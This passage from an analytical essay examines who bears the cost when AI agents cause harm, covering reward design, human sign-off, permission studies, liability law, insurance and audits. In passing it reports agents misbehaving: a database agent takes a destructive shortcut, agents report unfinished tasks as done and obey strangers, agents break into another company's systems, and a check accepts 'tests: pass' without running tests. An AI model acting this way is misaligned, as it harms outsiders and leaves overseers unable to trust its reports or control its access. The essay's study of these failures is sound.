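| Design | What it can price | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for damage | Damage that a detector can find before the attempt ends | Later harm; rare disasters, unless false alarms are rare too |
| Penalty for risky steps | Harm from any step on the developer's list | Harm from steps nobody thought to list |
| Grading that prices errors | Answering when the model can tell it is unsure | How much damage each error does |
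| Predicting risk and adding the price later | Costs that differ between deployers | Risks too rare to estimate |
| Monitoring for tricks, or repairing the tests | Passing without doing the work | Harm done by work that really passes |
| Penalty for side effects | Changes to anything the extra goals or scores depend on | Anything missing from the training environment or the scores |

The database shortcut completes the update without cheating, so a monitor that looks for tricks wouldn't flag it, and repairing a faulty test wouldn't discourage it. But the developer could count the update as complete only if the verifier can restore the database from the agent's backup. An attempt without a working backup would then earn 0, and the careful route would earn more reward without a large penalty or an estimate of the damage. This only works when being careful leaves something the verifier can inspect.

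The cost of poor maintainability is easier to estimate than the cost of a disaster. The fallback that skips unreadable records earns a script 0.02 more reward but adds 2.40 euros of expected repair work per task, equivalent to 0.048 on the reward scale. A reviewing model that recognised this habit could subtract 0.048 whenever it appeared. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of clean scripts, clean scripts would lose about 0.001 each on average. However, the developer would need a separate cost estimate for every bad habit, and nobody has good figures for what duplicated functions or needless fallbacks cost later.

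Losses to outsiders are the hardest to include in the reward. The developer would have to build the outsider's website or records into the training environment and then decide for itself how heavily to penalize damage to them. If Marklund and colleagues are right about how much information a very capable agent's reward must contain, no list of penalized harms will be long enough for such an agent.

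## Can a named person answer for work that nobody has time to check?

A named person can answer for an agent's work if they control how much the agent does and what it can access. If they only approve changes faster than they can read them, the company has someone to blame but is hardly any safer.

The usual proposal gives every agent a human owner who approves its work and answers for its failures. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* compares this to keeping a dog. The agent has responsibilities, but a person is accountable for what it does. An agent that takes an unauthorised action goes on probation, with narrower access and closer monitoring, and one that does serious harm goes out of service. The proposal gives somebody inside the company a larger cost share, as the first section uses the term.

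### Teams that run what they build

The strongest argument for ownership comes from software operations. Many companies used to have one team write programs and another keep them running, so the second team got woken up to deal with the first team's mistakes. In 2006 Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described the alternative as "you build it, you run it". Under that arrangement, a developer who skips a test may have to fix the resulting failure in the middle of the night.

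Error budgets, which Google's reliability engineers popularised, apply the same idea to the pace of releases. A team sets a target, such as keeping its service working 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day window. If three releases cause outages totalling 46 minutes, the team has exceeded its budget and releases only repairs until the older outages drop out of the window. A team that wants to release quickly therefore has its own reason to prevent outages.

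A similar rule could work for the database agent. Suppose the deployer runs 500 updates a week and stops the agent for a week whenever it destroys a database. A week of careful work earns 500 × 0.90 × 50 = 22,500 euros. The shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a stoppage, so it costs an expected 22.50 euros per task in lost earnings, nine times what it gains. That would deter even a deployer that bears only 2% of the damage, unless it could catch up on the missed work later. But the deployer has to impose the stoppage on itself, and if it bears so little of the damage, it has little reason to adopt such a rule or keep to it near a deadline.

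An error budget also covers only the failures that the team measures. If the team measures only page speed, an online shop may stay within its error budget even with half its customer records missing.

### When approval outruns understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that approving changes one by one stops working once agents produce enough of them. They distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to work out in the time available what the decision does and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both the authority and the capacity to make it.

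Suppose agents produce 100 changes a day and one reviewer has six hours to check them, which leaves 3.6 minutes for each. If understanding a change takes 20 minutes, the reviewer can study 18 and approve the other 82 unread, or skim all 100. Either way, the records show the same 100 approvals under one name.

If one of the changes fails, the reviewer can point out that the automated tests passed. Those tests may depend on the agent's own report. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a program that accepts a change if the agent's output contains the words "tests: pass", without running any tests. They also argue that adding automated checks makes the responsibility vacuum worse, because a reviewer short of time will look at their results instead of the code.

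The paper offers no measurements, but its premise about volume is realistic. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the share of changes that no person reviewed nearly tripled. The paper's claim that review collapses suddenly past some threshold is less convincing. A reviewer who picks the 18 riskiest changes out of 100 still does useful work. More automated checks may also reduce the number of failures, even if fewer people understand the code.

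The number of changes a reviewer can cover also depends on what they have to find out. Checking that a database update has a working backup might take two minutes, so a reviewer could check 180 updates in six hours. They would learn little about the quality of the code but could prevent the most damaging failure.

### What a company can do about it

Romanchuk and Bondar give companies three options. One is to slow the agents to a pace that people can follow. In the example, that means 18 changes a day, or six reviewers to check all 100. At 60 euros an hour, a 20-minute review costs 20 euros. That is worth paying to prevent 100 euros of expected harm, but not to check a change to a button's colour.

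A company could also make someone responsible for the whole stream of changes, much as a team is responsible for its error budget. This owner needs to know how often changes go wrong but doesn't have to understand every one. Suppose five of each day's 100 changes contain a serious flaw, and the owner studies a random 18. The chance of finding at least one flaw is about 64% on the first day and over 99% within five days. Most of the flawed changes would already be in use by then, so the company has to accept some failures. Random checks of the agent's logs could also catch the database shortcut before it destroys anything.

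The last option is to let agents release changes on their own authority and hold the company liable for any harm. Romanchuk and Bondar say this formalises the responsibility vacuum instead of removing it, and that the law for it is largely undeveloped.

They exclude reversible actions from their argument, which suggests that a company has a fourth option, to make more of its agents' actions reversible. When Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, it gave customers time to undo mistakes that nobody had caught beforehand. This is often cheaper than hiring reviewers, though it doesn't help with a leaked password or a sent email.

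### Is accountability mathematically impossible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a stronger claim. They present a proof that, once agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions:

- Only those whose actions affected an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
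- At least one individual bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and agents influence each other. Each agent gets an autonomy score, which is the fraction of its actions that fall outside human approval multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that are independent of its supervisor's. Λ is the lowest score in the loop. Under Tibebu and Shemtaga's assumptions, certain outcomes arise only from the loop as a whole, and no member can foresee them with a probability above 1 − Λ. A loop of n members can therefore bear at most

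**n · (1 − Λ)**

of the responsibility. This is less than 1 whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/n. In a loop of three with Λ at 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, which leaves 10% of the responsibility with nobody.

None of the paper's three basic examples is in this position. The threshold for a loop of three is about 0.67. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, while a government office has no loop because the agents don't respond when officials review their work. All the paper's scores are hypothetical, and Tibebu and Shemtaga had to raise the trading agents' autonomy to produce a failure. They acknowledge that their simulations test only whether the model is consistent with itself.

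If an agent submits work and a person only accepts or rejects it, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agent is. But loops are common. An engineer who comments on an agent's patch and gets a revised version back is arguably in a loop of two, for which the threshold is only 0.5. To know whether such work crosses that threshold, researchers would have to measure autonomy in real deployments, which Tibebu and Shemtaga leave for later.

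The condition about foresight is a bigger problem. Suppose an engineer knows that the shortcut destroys a database once in 1,000 times and orders it anyway. Their share of the responsibility can't exceed 0.1%, because they foresaw the loss with a probability of only 0.001. If three people knew and agreed, they could bear at most 0.3% between them, and nobody would be responsible for the other 99.7%. This gap appears even without a loop or any AI. By the same rule, a drunk driver would bear very little responsibility for a crash, since most drunk journeys end safely. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the foresight probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false for rare accidents.

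They also define the critical outcomes as ones that nobody outside the loop affects. This excludes the influence of the manager who decided what the agent could access and how many changes it should make each day, yet that manager is the person who should be the owner. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that ordinary deployments can't have an accountable owner.

### The moral crumple zone

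A company can easily name a person to answer for an AI agent's work, but it may name the wrong one. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they barely controlled because they were the nearest human, which protects the technology and its makers.

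One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, though years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. The reviewer with 3.6 minutes per change is in a similar position. The engineer in Amazon's December outage, which the company blamed on user error, may have been too.

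### How carefully people check agents' requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, which makes the user responsible for each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

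Anthropic used this result to justify making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, which probably made them less careful. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an independent experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each decision. They approved 40% of the seven excessive actions and 94% of the actions the task required. One of the seven was a harmless call to an airport, which most of them approved. Without that call, the 40% falls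 to 32%.

These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because there were only 18 requests and each described the action in plain language. A second group did worse. Its members first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Yan's design doesn't show why. The comparison is also weaker because Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended.

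Practitioners describe similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the real figures are probably worse. However, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so at least some save their attention for riskier requests.

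Reading an approval request carefully may not be enough if the request doesn't make clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script may show only a short command, not what the script does. The reports cover only cases that ended in damage, so they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

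According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate alone is little evidence that users aren't checking, since most requests are probably safe, and people may reject plans as a matter of taste rather than safety. Even so, the difference suggests that people engage more with an occasional question about the direction of the work than with hundreds of questions about single commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough to get the user's full attention.

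### The reply that there is no gap

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a special problem of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga trace the idea of a "responsibility gap" to Matthias, who argued in 2004 that it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for a machine whose learned behaviour nobody could predict. They cite Königs, who doubts that such gaps are a real problem, and Tigard, whose 2021 paper is titled *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*.

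Practitioners who make the same point usually argue from the choices people made beforehand. Someone decided what the agent could access, how fast it should work and which safeguards to leave out. A dog's owner doesn't have to predict a particular bite to be responsible for letting the dog off the lead. In the example of 100 changes a day, someone chose that number and assigned only one reviewer. That person had the authority to set the pace and could have calculated that it left no time for review.

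This answers Romanchuk and Bondar well. Their definition requires someone who understood the individual change, but a person can be responsible for a process without understanding everything it produces. It is a poor defence of the usual sign-off, though, because if responsibility comes from choosing the pace and the access, it belongs mainly to the manager who chose them rather than the engineer who clicks "approve".

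Several people may also have made these choices, each knowing only some of the facts. At PocketOS, someone stored a powerful token without knowing what it could do, while Railway had decided how deletions worked. There were enough people to hold responsible, but a single named owner at PocketOS would have controlled only some of the causes.

### What an owner needs

Ownership changes behaviour only if the owner has time to check the work, authority to refuse it, and something to lose if it fails. A personal stake does little without the other two. An owner might have a yearly bonus of 10,000 euros that the company cancels if the agent destroys a database. If the agent makes 100 updates a day by the shortcut and the owner can't stop it, there is about a 14% chance of 20 working days passing without an accident. The owner will probably lose the bonus in the first month whatever they do, and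 after that has no bonus left to protect. If the owner can insist on backups, each shortcut they allow costs them an expected 10 euros, so they have a good reason to refuse.

The company's other incentives must not discourage owners from using their authority to refuse changes. If an owner's performance target counts merged changes, each rejection makes the target harder to meet. An error budget helps because the team has agreed in advance when releases will stop, so the owner doesn't have to win an argument with a manager each time.

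The named person must also be able to control the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines, and assigned each agent a human owner. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Some agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, and several reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. These are case studies of deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often such failures happen in normal use. But an owner who relies on the agent's reports may approve work that was never done, and one whose agent follows strangers' instructions may have to answer for instructions they never gave.

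A large personal penalty can also encourage an owner to hide failures, which is why many operations teams investigate outages without assigning individual blame. Being on call gives the owner a milder stake that is harder to avoid, because they have to deal with a failure whether or not anyone blames them. But it covers only failures that set off the company's own alarms, so when an agent overloads someone else's website, that website's staff have to respond instead of the owner.

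## Do liability and insurance return the cost to those who decide?

Liability makes a company pay for its agent's damage only if the victim can trace the damage, the law covers that kind of loss, and the company has the money. Many losses from AI agents don't meet all three conditions. Insurance can supply the money, but if the insurer can't see how the agent works, the insured company may have less reason to be careful.

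When all three conditions hold, the cost share s is 1. The law can still work with a much smaller share, because any share above 2.5% deters the deployer in the running example.

### Two firms that expect to pay 2 euros

A deployer still takes the shortcut if it has only 2,000 euros, or if it has plenty of money but only one victim in 50 traces the loss and wins compensation. In either case it expects to pay 2 euros per task, less than the 2.50 euros it gains.

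In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed judgment-proof firms, which can't pay the damages they might owe. These firms take less care than the harm would justify, and they have little reason to buy liability insurance, which would mostly protect their victims.

Higher damages would deter only the solvent deployer. In 1998 Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky recommended setting damages at the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay, which here gives 100,000 / 0.02 = 5 million euros. The solvent deployer would then expect to pay the full 100 euros per task. The deployer with 2,000 euros loses the same 2,000 whether it owes 100,000 or 5 million. To deter that deployer, the law would have to require it to hold more than 2,500 euros in reserve, or to buy insurance, before it starts work.

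### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. In the formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The careful route costs 2.50 euros in lost completions and prevents 100 euros of harm, so skipping it is negligent. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was.

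The choice of rule makes no difference if the careful route never destroys anything. But suppose the careful route destroys a database once in 2,000 tasks and the shortcut does so three times in 2,000.

| Per task | Careful route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 50 euros | 150 euros |
| Expected payment by a firm with 2,000 euros, strict liability | 1 euro | 3 euros |
| Expected payment by the same firm, negligence | 0 | 3 euros |

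Under strict liability, the shortcut adds 2 euros to the firm's expected payments but gains the firm 2.50 euros, so the firm takes the shortcut. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so the shortcut adds 3 euros to expected payments and the firm makes its backups instead. Shavell proved a general version of this result.

With the same numbers, strict liability works better than negligence when the firm can pay damages. A careful update earns 45 euros on average and causes 50 euros of harm. Under negligence, a careful firm pays for none of that harm, so it keeps selling updates that cause more harm than they earn. Under strict liability, it loses 5 euros on each update and has to stop or find a safer method.

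To find negligence, a court must also know what the company did and what it should have done. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. In its summary of the bill, the institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence about training and safety choices is inside the developer's labs. That is a good argument for making developers disclose evidence, but a somewhat weaker one for strict liability, since courts already try complicated cases about drugs and aircraft. Strict liability can also suppress useful agents, because a developer would pay for all the harm its agents do while collecting only part of the benefit, with the rest going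 to customers and the public.

### Charging for disasters that haven't happened

Some harms would exceed any developer's assets, and neither rule deters them well. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, but the same failure could have ended in catastrophe. The added damages would cover the larger risk. Weil combines this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

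Suppose one shortcut in 10 million causes a disaster costing 10 billion euros, which adds 1,000 euros of expected harm per task. Ordinary accidents happen once in 1,000 tasks, so to cover that harm, courts would have to award 1,000 / 0.001 = 1 million euros in punitive damages for each accident, on top of the 100,000 in compensation.

That is ten times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil wants to drop. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and an estimate a hundred times too high would make the award a hundred times too high.

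A more basic difficulty is that the proposal works only if the failures that could cause a catastrophe also cause smaller accidents first. Agents that break into other companies' systems fit this condition fairly well, because the small break-ins resemble the large ones. But if a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier accident for which a court could charge for the risk.

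### What the law covers in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

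The directive doesn't help the shop owner in the running example, however, because only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deleted the family photographs could have a claim, but PocketOS and Hugging Face wouldn't, even if their cases arose in the EU today. Businesses there have to rely on their contracts or on national negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

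In the United States, victims mostly depend on general law. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is one of the few statutes written with autonomous AI in mind. Its central provision, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law doesn't create a new right to compensation, and defendants may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault.

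The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue. Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was breaking in. The law works better when the company intended the access. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a federal court in March 2026 ordered Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts, which the users had agreed to but Amazon had not. An appeal is before the Ninth Circuit.

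So a company faces more risk under this statute for a feature it designed than for an intrusion it failed to notice. This gives developers a slightly perverse incentive not to examine too closely what their agents do.

Victims can also sue under product liability law, though American courts haven't settled whether AI is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product.

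### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". In the same article, Weil says an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

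Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two approaches. Liability is attractive when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, and it costs the government little until someone is harmed. Regulation is better when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it or are likely to avoid being sued. All of this applies to AI agents. A developer knows far more about its training runs than any official does, which supports the administration's view. But small deployers have few assets, and outsiders often can't tell whose agent harmed them.

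Two proposals in Congress would extend liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its terms:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable, in criminal as well as civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards.
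- The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

This would largely solve the problem of proving intent. A prosecutor would no longer have to show that the developer wanted the break-in, only that the developer ignored a capability it should have known about. The standard is still a form of negligence, so a court would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable. The bill also covers only hacking. The database agent has permission to change the shop's records, so its shortcut probably wouldn't qualify as hacking.

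Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further because, according to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that she released it on 7 October as draft legislation, an earlier stage than a bill before Congress.

Neither proposal is law. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright described the Hawley–Murphy bill as still pending and found no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

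### The suits against OpenAI

Hugging Face hasn't sued over the break-in at the company, but others have. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued first. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST doesn't claim to have been hacked. LASST's founder decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

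Florida was already suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm linked to ChatGPT. In September it asked for a temporary injunction that would also restrict new models (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

| Plaintiff | Date | Main claim | What the plaintiff wants |
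|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | 29 September 2026 | Breach of California's computer-crime law | An order keeping OpenAI's technology out of other people's systems |
| Florida | June 2026; injunction request 28 September | An unsafe product and misleading claims about safety | No new models without guardrails that a third party has approved; no advertising of ChatGPT as safe; no access for minors |
| California | 16 November 2026 | Unfair business practices and public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, civil penalties, restitution, surrender of profits |

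OpenAI calls the LASST suit "completely without merit". It told CBS News that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The LASST suit and Florida's request were unresolved on 9 November.

LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But the computer-crime law LASST invokes applies to someone who acts "knowingly and without permission", and barring a defence doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Other companies would learn a good deal about their own liability from a ruling on that point.

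California is seeking up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would come to at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger, since California courts have counted each misleading communication separately in other consumer cases. Being ordered to surrender profits and change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

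None of these suits would compensate Hugging Face for its staff's time. They could still increase OpenAI's share of the cost, because deterrence depends on how much the injurer pays, not on who receives it. California's investigators also seem to have uncovered facts that a private victim couldn't have found alone. Xinhua reports that, by California's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

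### What an insurer can see

Suppose the law makes the deployer with 2,000 euros buy insurance for the full 100,000. An insurer that can check each task for a backup would charge almost nothing for updates with a backup and 100 euros for each one without. The deployer would then make backups, and a victim would get paid if something still went wrong.

If the insurer can't check which route the agent took, it has to charge the same premium for both. The deployer then gains 2.50 euros from each shortcut while the insurer pays for the damage, so the moral hazard is worse than without insurance. The insurer would expect to pay 100 euros in claims per task, but an update done by the shortcut earns only 47.50 euros, so no premium would suit both sides.

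Insurers usually limit this problem with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Any deductible above 2,500 euros would make the shortcut unprofitable again. The smaller deployer can't afford one that large, which is why it needed insurance. Its insurer therefore has to inspect its work or refuse coverage.

An insurer, like a large developer, can pool the records of many deployers, so it can price a risk that a single deployer's record is too short to reveal. But it also needs failures to be fairly independent of each other. If thousands of its customers use the same model and an update makes that model more error-prone, they may all file claims in the same week.

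Some insurers have responded by withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, for use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. An exclusion gives a solvent company more reason to be careful because it must bear its own losses, but if the company cannot pay damages, the victim bears the loss.

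Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The policy might not help a customer whose agent has destroyed one database per thousand tasks from the beginning, since its performance has not worsened. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, sells insurance for agents together with a safety standard and tests of whether agents meet it, so it at least tries to observe the precautions it is pricing.

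It is unclear how much such policies improve safety. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less to reduce their customers' risks than the theory suggests. If an insurer spends money finding out which precautions work, its competitors may copy the results for free.

### Who pays the auditor

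Audits could give insurers and courts the information they lack. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to third-party audits. Companies that didn't comply would face civil penalties and injunctions. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which includes independent evaluation of the most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Both are federal proposals, and Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October.

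An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has an incentive to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

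Smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than an AI agent's judgement. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an audit requirement needs rules about who picks and pays the auditor, and that honest audits can change how a plant operates.

### Developer or deployer?

The security researcher Bruce Schneier wants the law to treat an agent like an employee of whoever deploys it. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a company would otherwise have a reason to replace its staff with AI, since it would answer for a human writer's mistakes but not for a machine's. He cites a German court that held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries. (Google both developed and deployed that system, so the case doesn't help to divide liability between the two.)

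The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would place liability mainly on developers. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes but could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. Victims would get paid, but many deployers would have no reason to make backups unless courts counted a missing backup as misuse.

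The developer and the deployer can share liability, because a small share of the cost is enough to deter either. If the developer in the running example pays 10% of each loss and the deployer pays 90%, the developer faces an expected cost of 10 euros from the shortcut against a gain of 5 cents, and the deployer faces an expected cost of 90 euros against a gain of 2.50 euros.

This division fails when the deployer can't pay its 90%. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect everything from either party, which can then try to recover the other's share. If the deployer has only 2,000 euros, the developer must pay the remaining 98,000. That gives the developer a reason to check who its customers are and to make the backup hard to switch off. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 includes such a rule and would also stop companies from enforcing contract terms that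 unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Developers could object that they would be insuring customers whose systems they never see. They could charge for that risk, but careful deployers would then subsidise careless ones unless the developer could tell them apart.

### Could the law punish the agent itself?

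In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that liability for people and companies won't be enough, because agents make many decisions that nobody reviews. They want the law to act on the agents too. They argue that a competent agent pursuing a goal, whether or not it is conscious, will avoid harmful conduct if the penalty would set back that goal more than the conduct advances it.

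A court would first have to work out which agent to punish. In one paper's opening story, a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. It creates seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the route.

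Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects each action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identification finds the boundaries of the agent itself, a lasting unit with coherent goals that a penalty could influence. A penalty has no deterrent effect if it falls on a different copy with different goals.

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and humans own. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legal actions needs a digital certificate, so a court can trace the action to the company and then to its owners. The managing AI can give limited permissions to other agents. Since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, the manager has reason to share control only with agents that share its goals. A-corps that choose these agents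 badly lose their resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave, over time, like single agents that take precautions to avoid paying damages.

The certificate would make tracing much easier, and deployers could adopt that part without the rest. The claim about deterrence is harder to accept for present systems, because an agent takes precautions against losing money only if its training or instructions make it respond to that loss. The database agent learned to complete updates, and a fine on a company account would not affect it unless someone made the balance part of its task. An A-corp can also be judgment-proof. An owner could put 2,000 euros into each of fifty A-corps, and each would be in the position of the small deployer above, so the scheme would need rules on minimum capital or insurance.

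Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, use maritime law as a model. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest that a court could similarly seize the money or software of an agent that keeps running after its owner has died. But a ship is valuable and can be in only one place, whereas someone can copy an agent's software before a court seizes it, and the seized copy may be worth nothing to the victim. The comparison works better for the agent's money. Even with ships, arrest is expected to pay the creditor and put pressure on the owner, not to change how the ship itself operates.

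### Has liability changed how anyone builds agents?

No study has yet shown that liability changes how developers train their agents. Hawley predicted at a Senate hearing that companies would give more attention to training if they knew they would be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

The timing of events at OpenAI doesn't settle whether the threat of liability influenced the company. It paused some of its training in August 2026, over a month before LASST filed the first suit about the break-in. Fear of a suit may have contributed, but so may customers, the press and the staff's own alarm. In its answer to LASST, OpenAI now cites its technical report, its slower development and the model it held back. That at least shows that a company can use such steps in its defence, which gives other companies a legal reason to take them.

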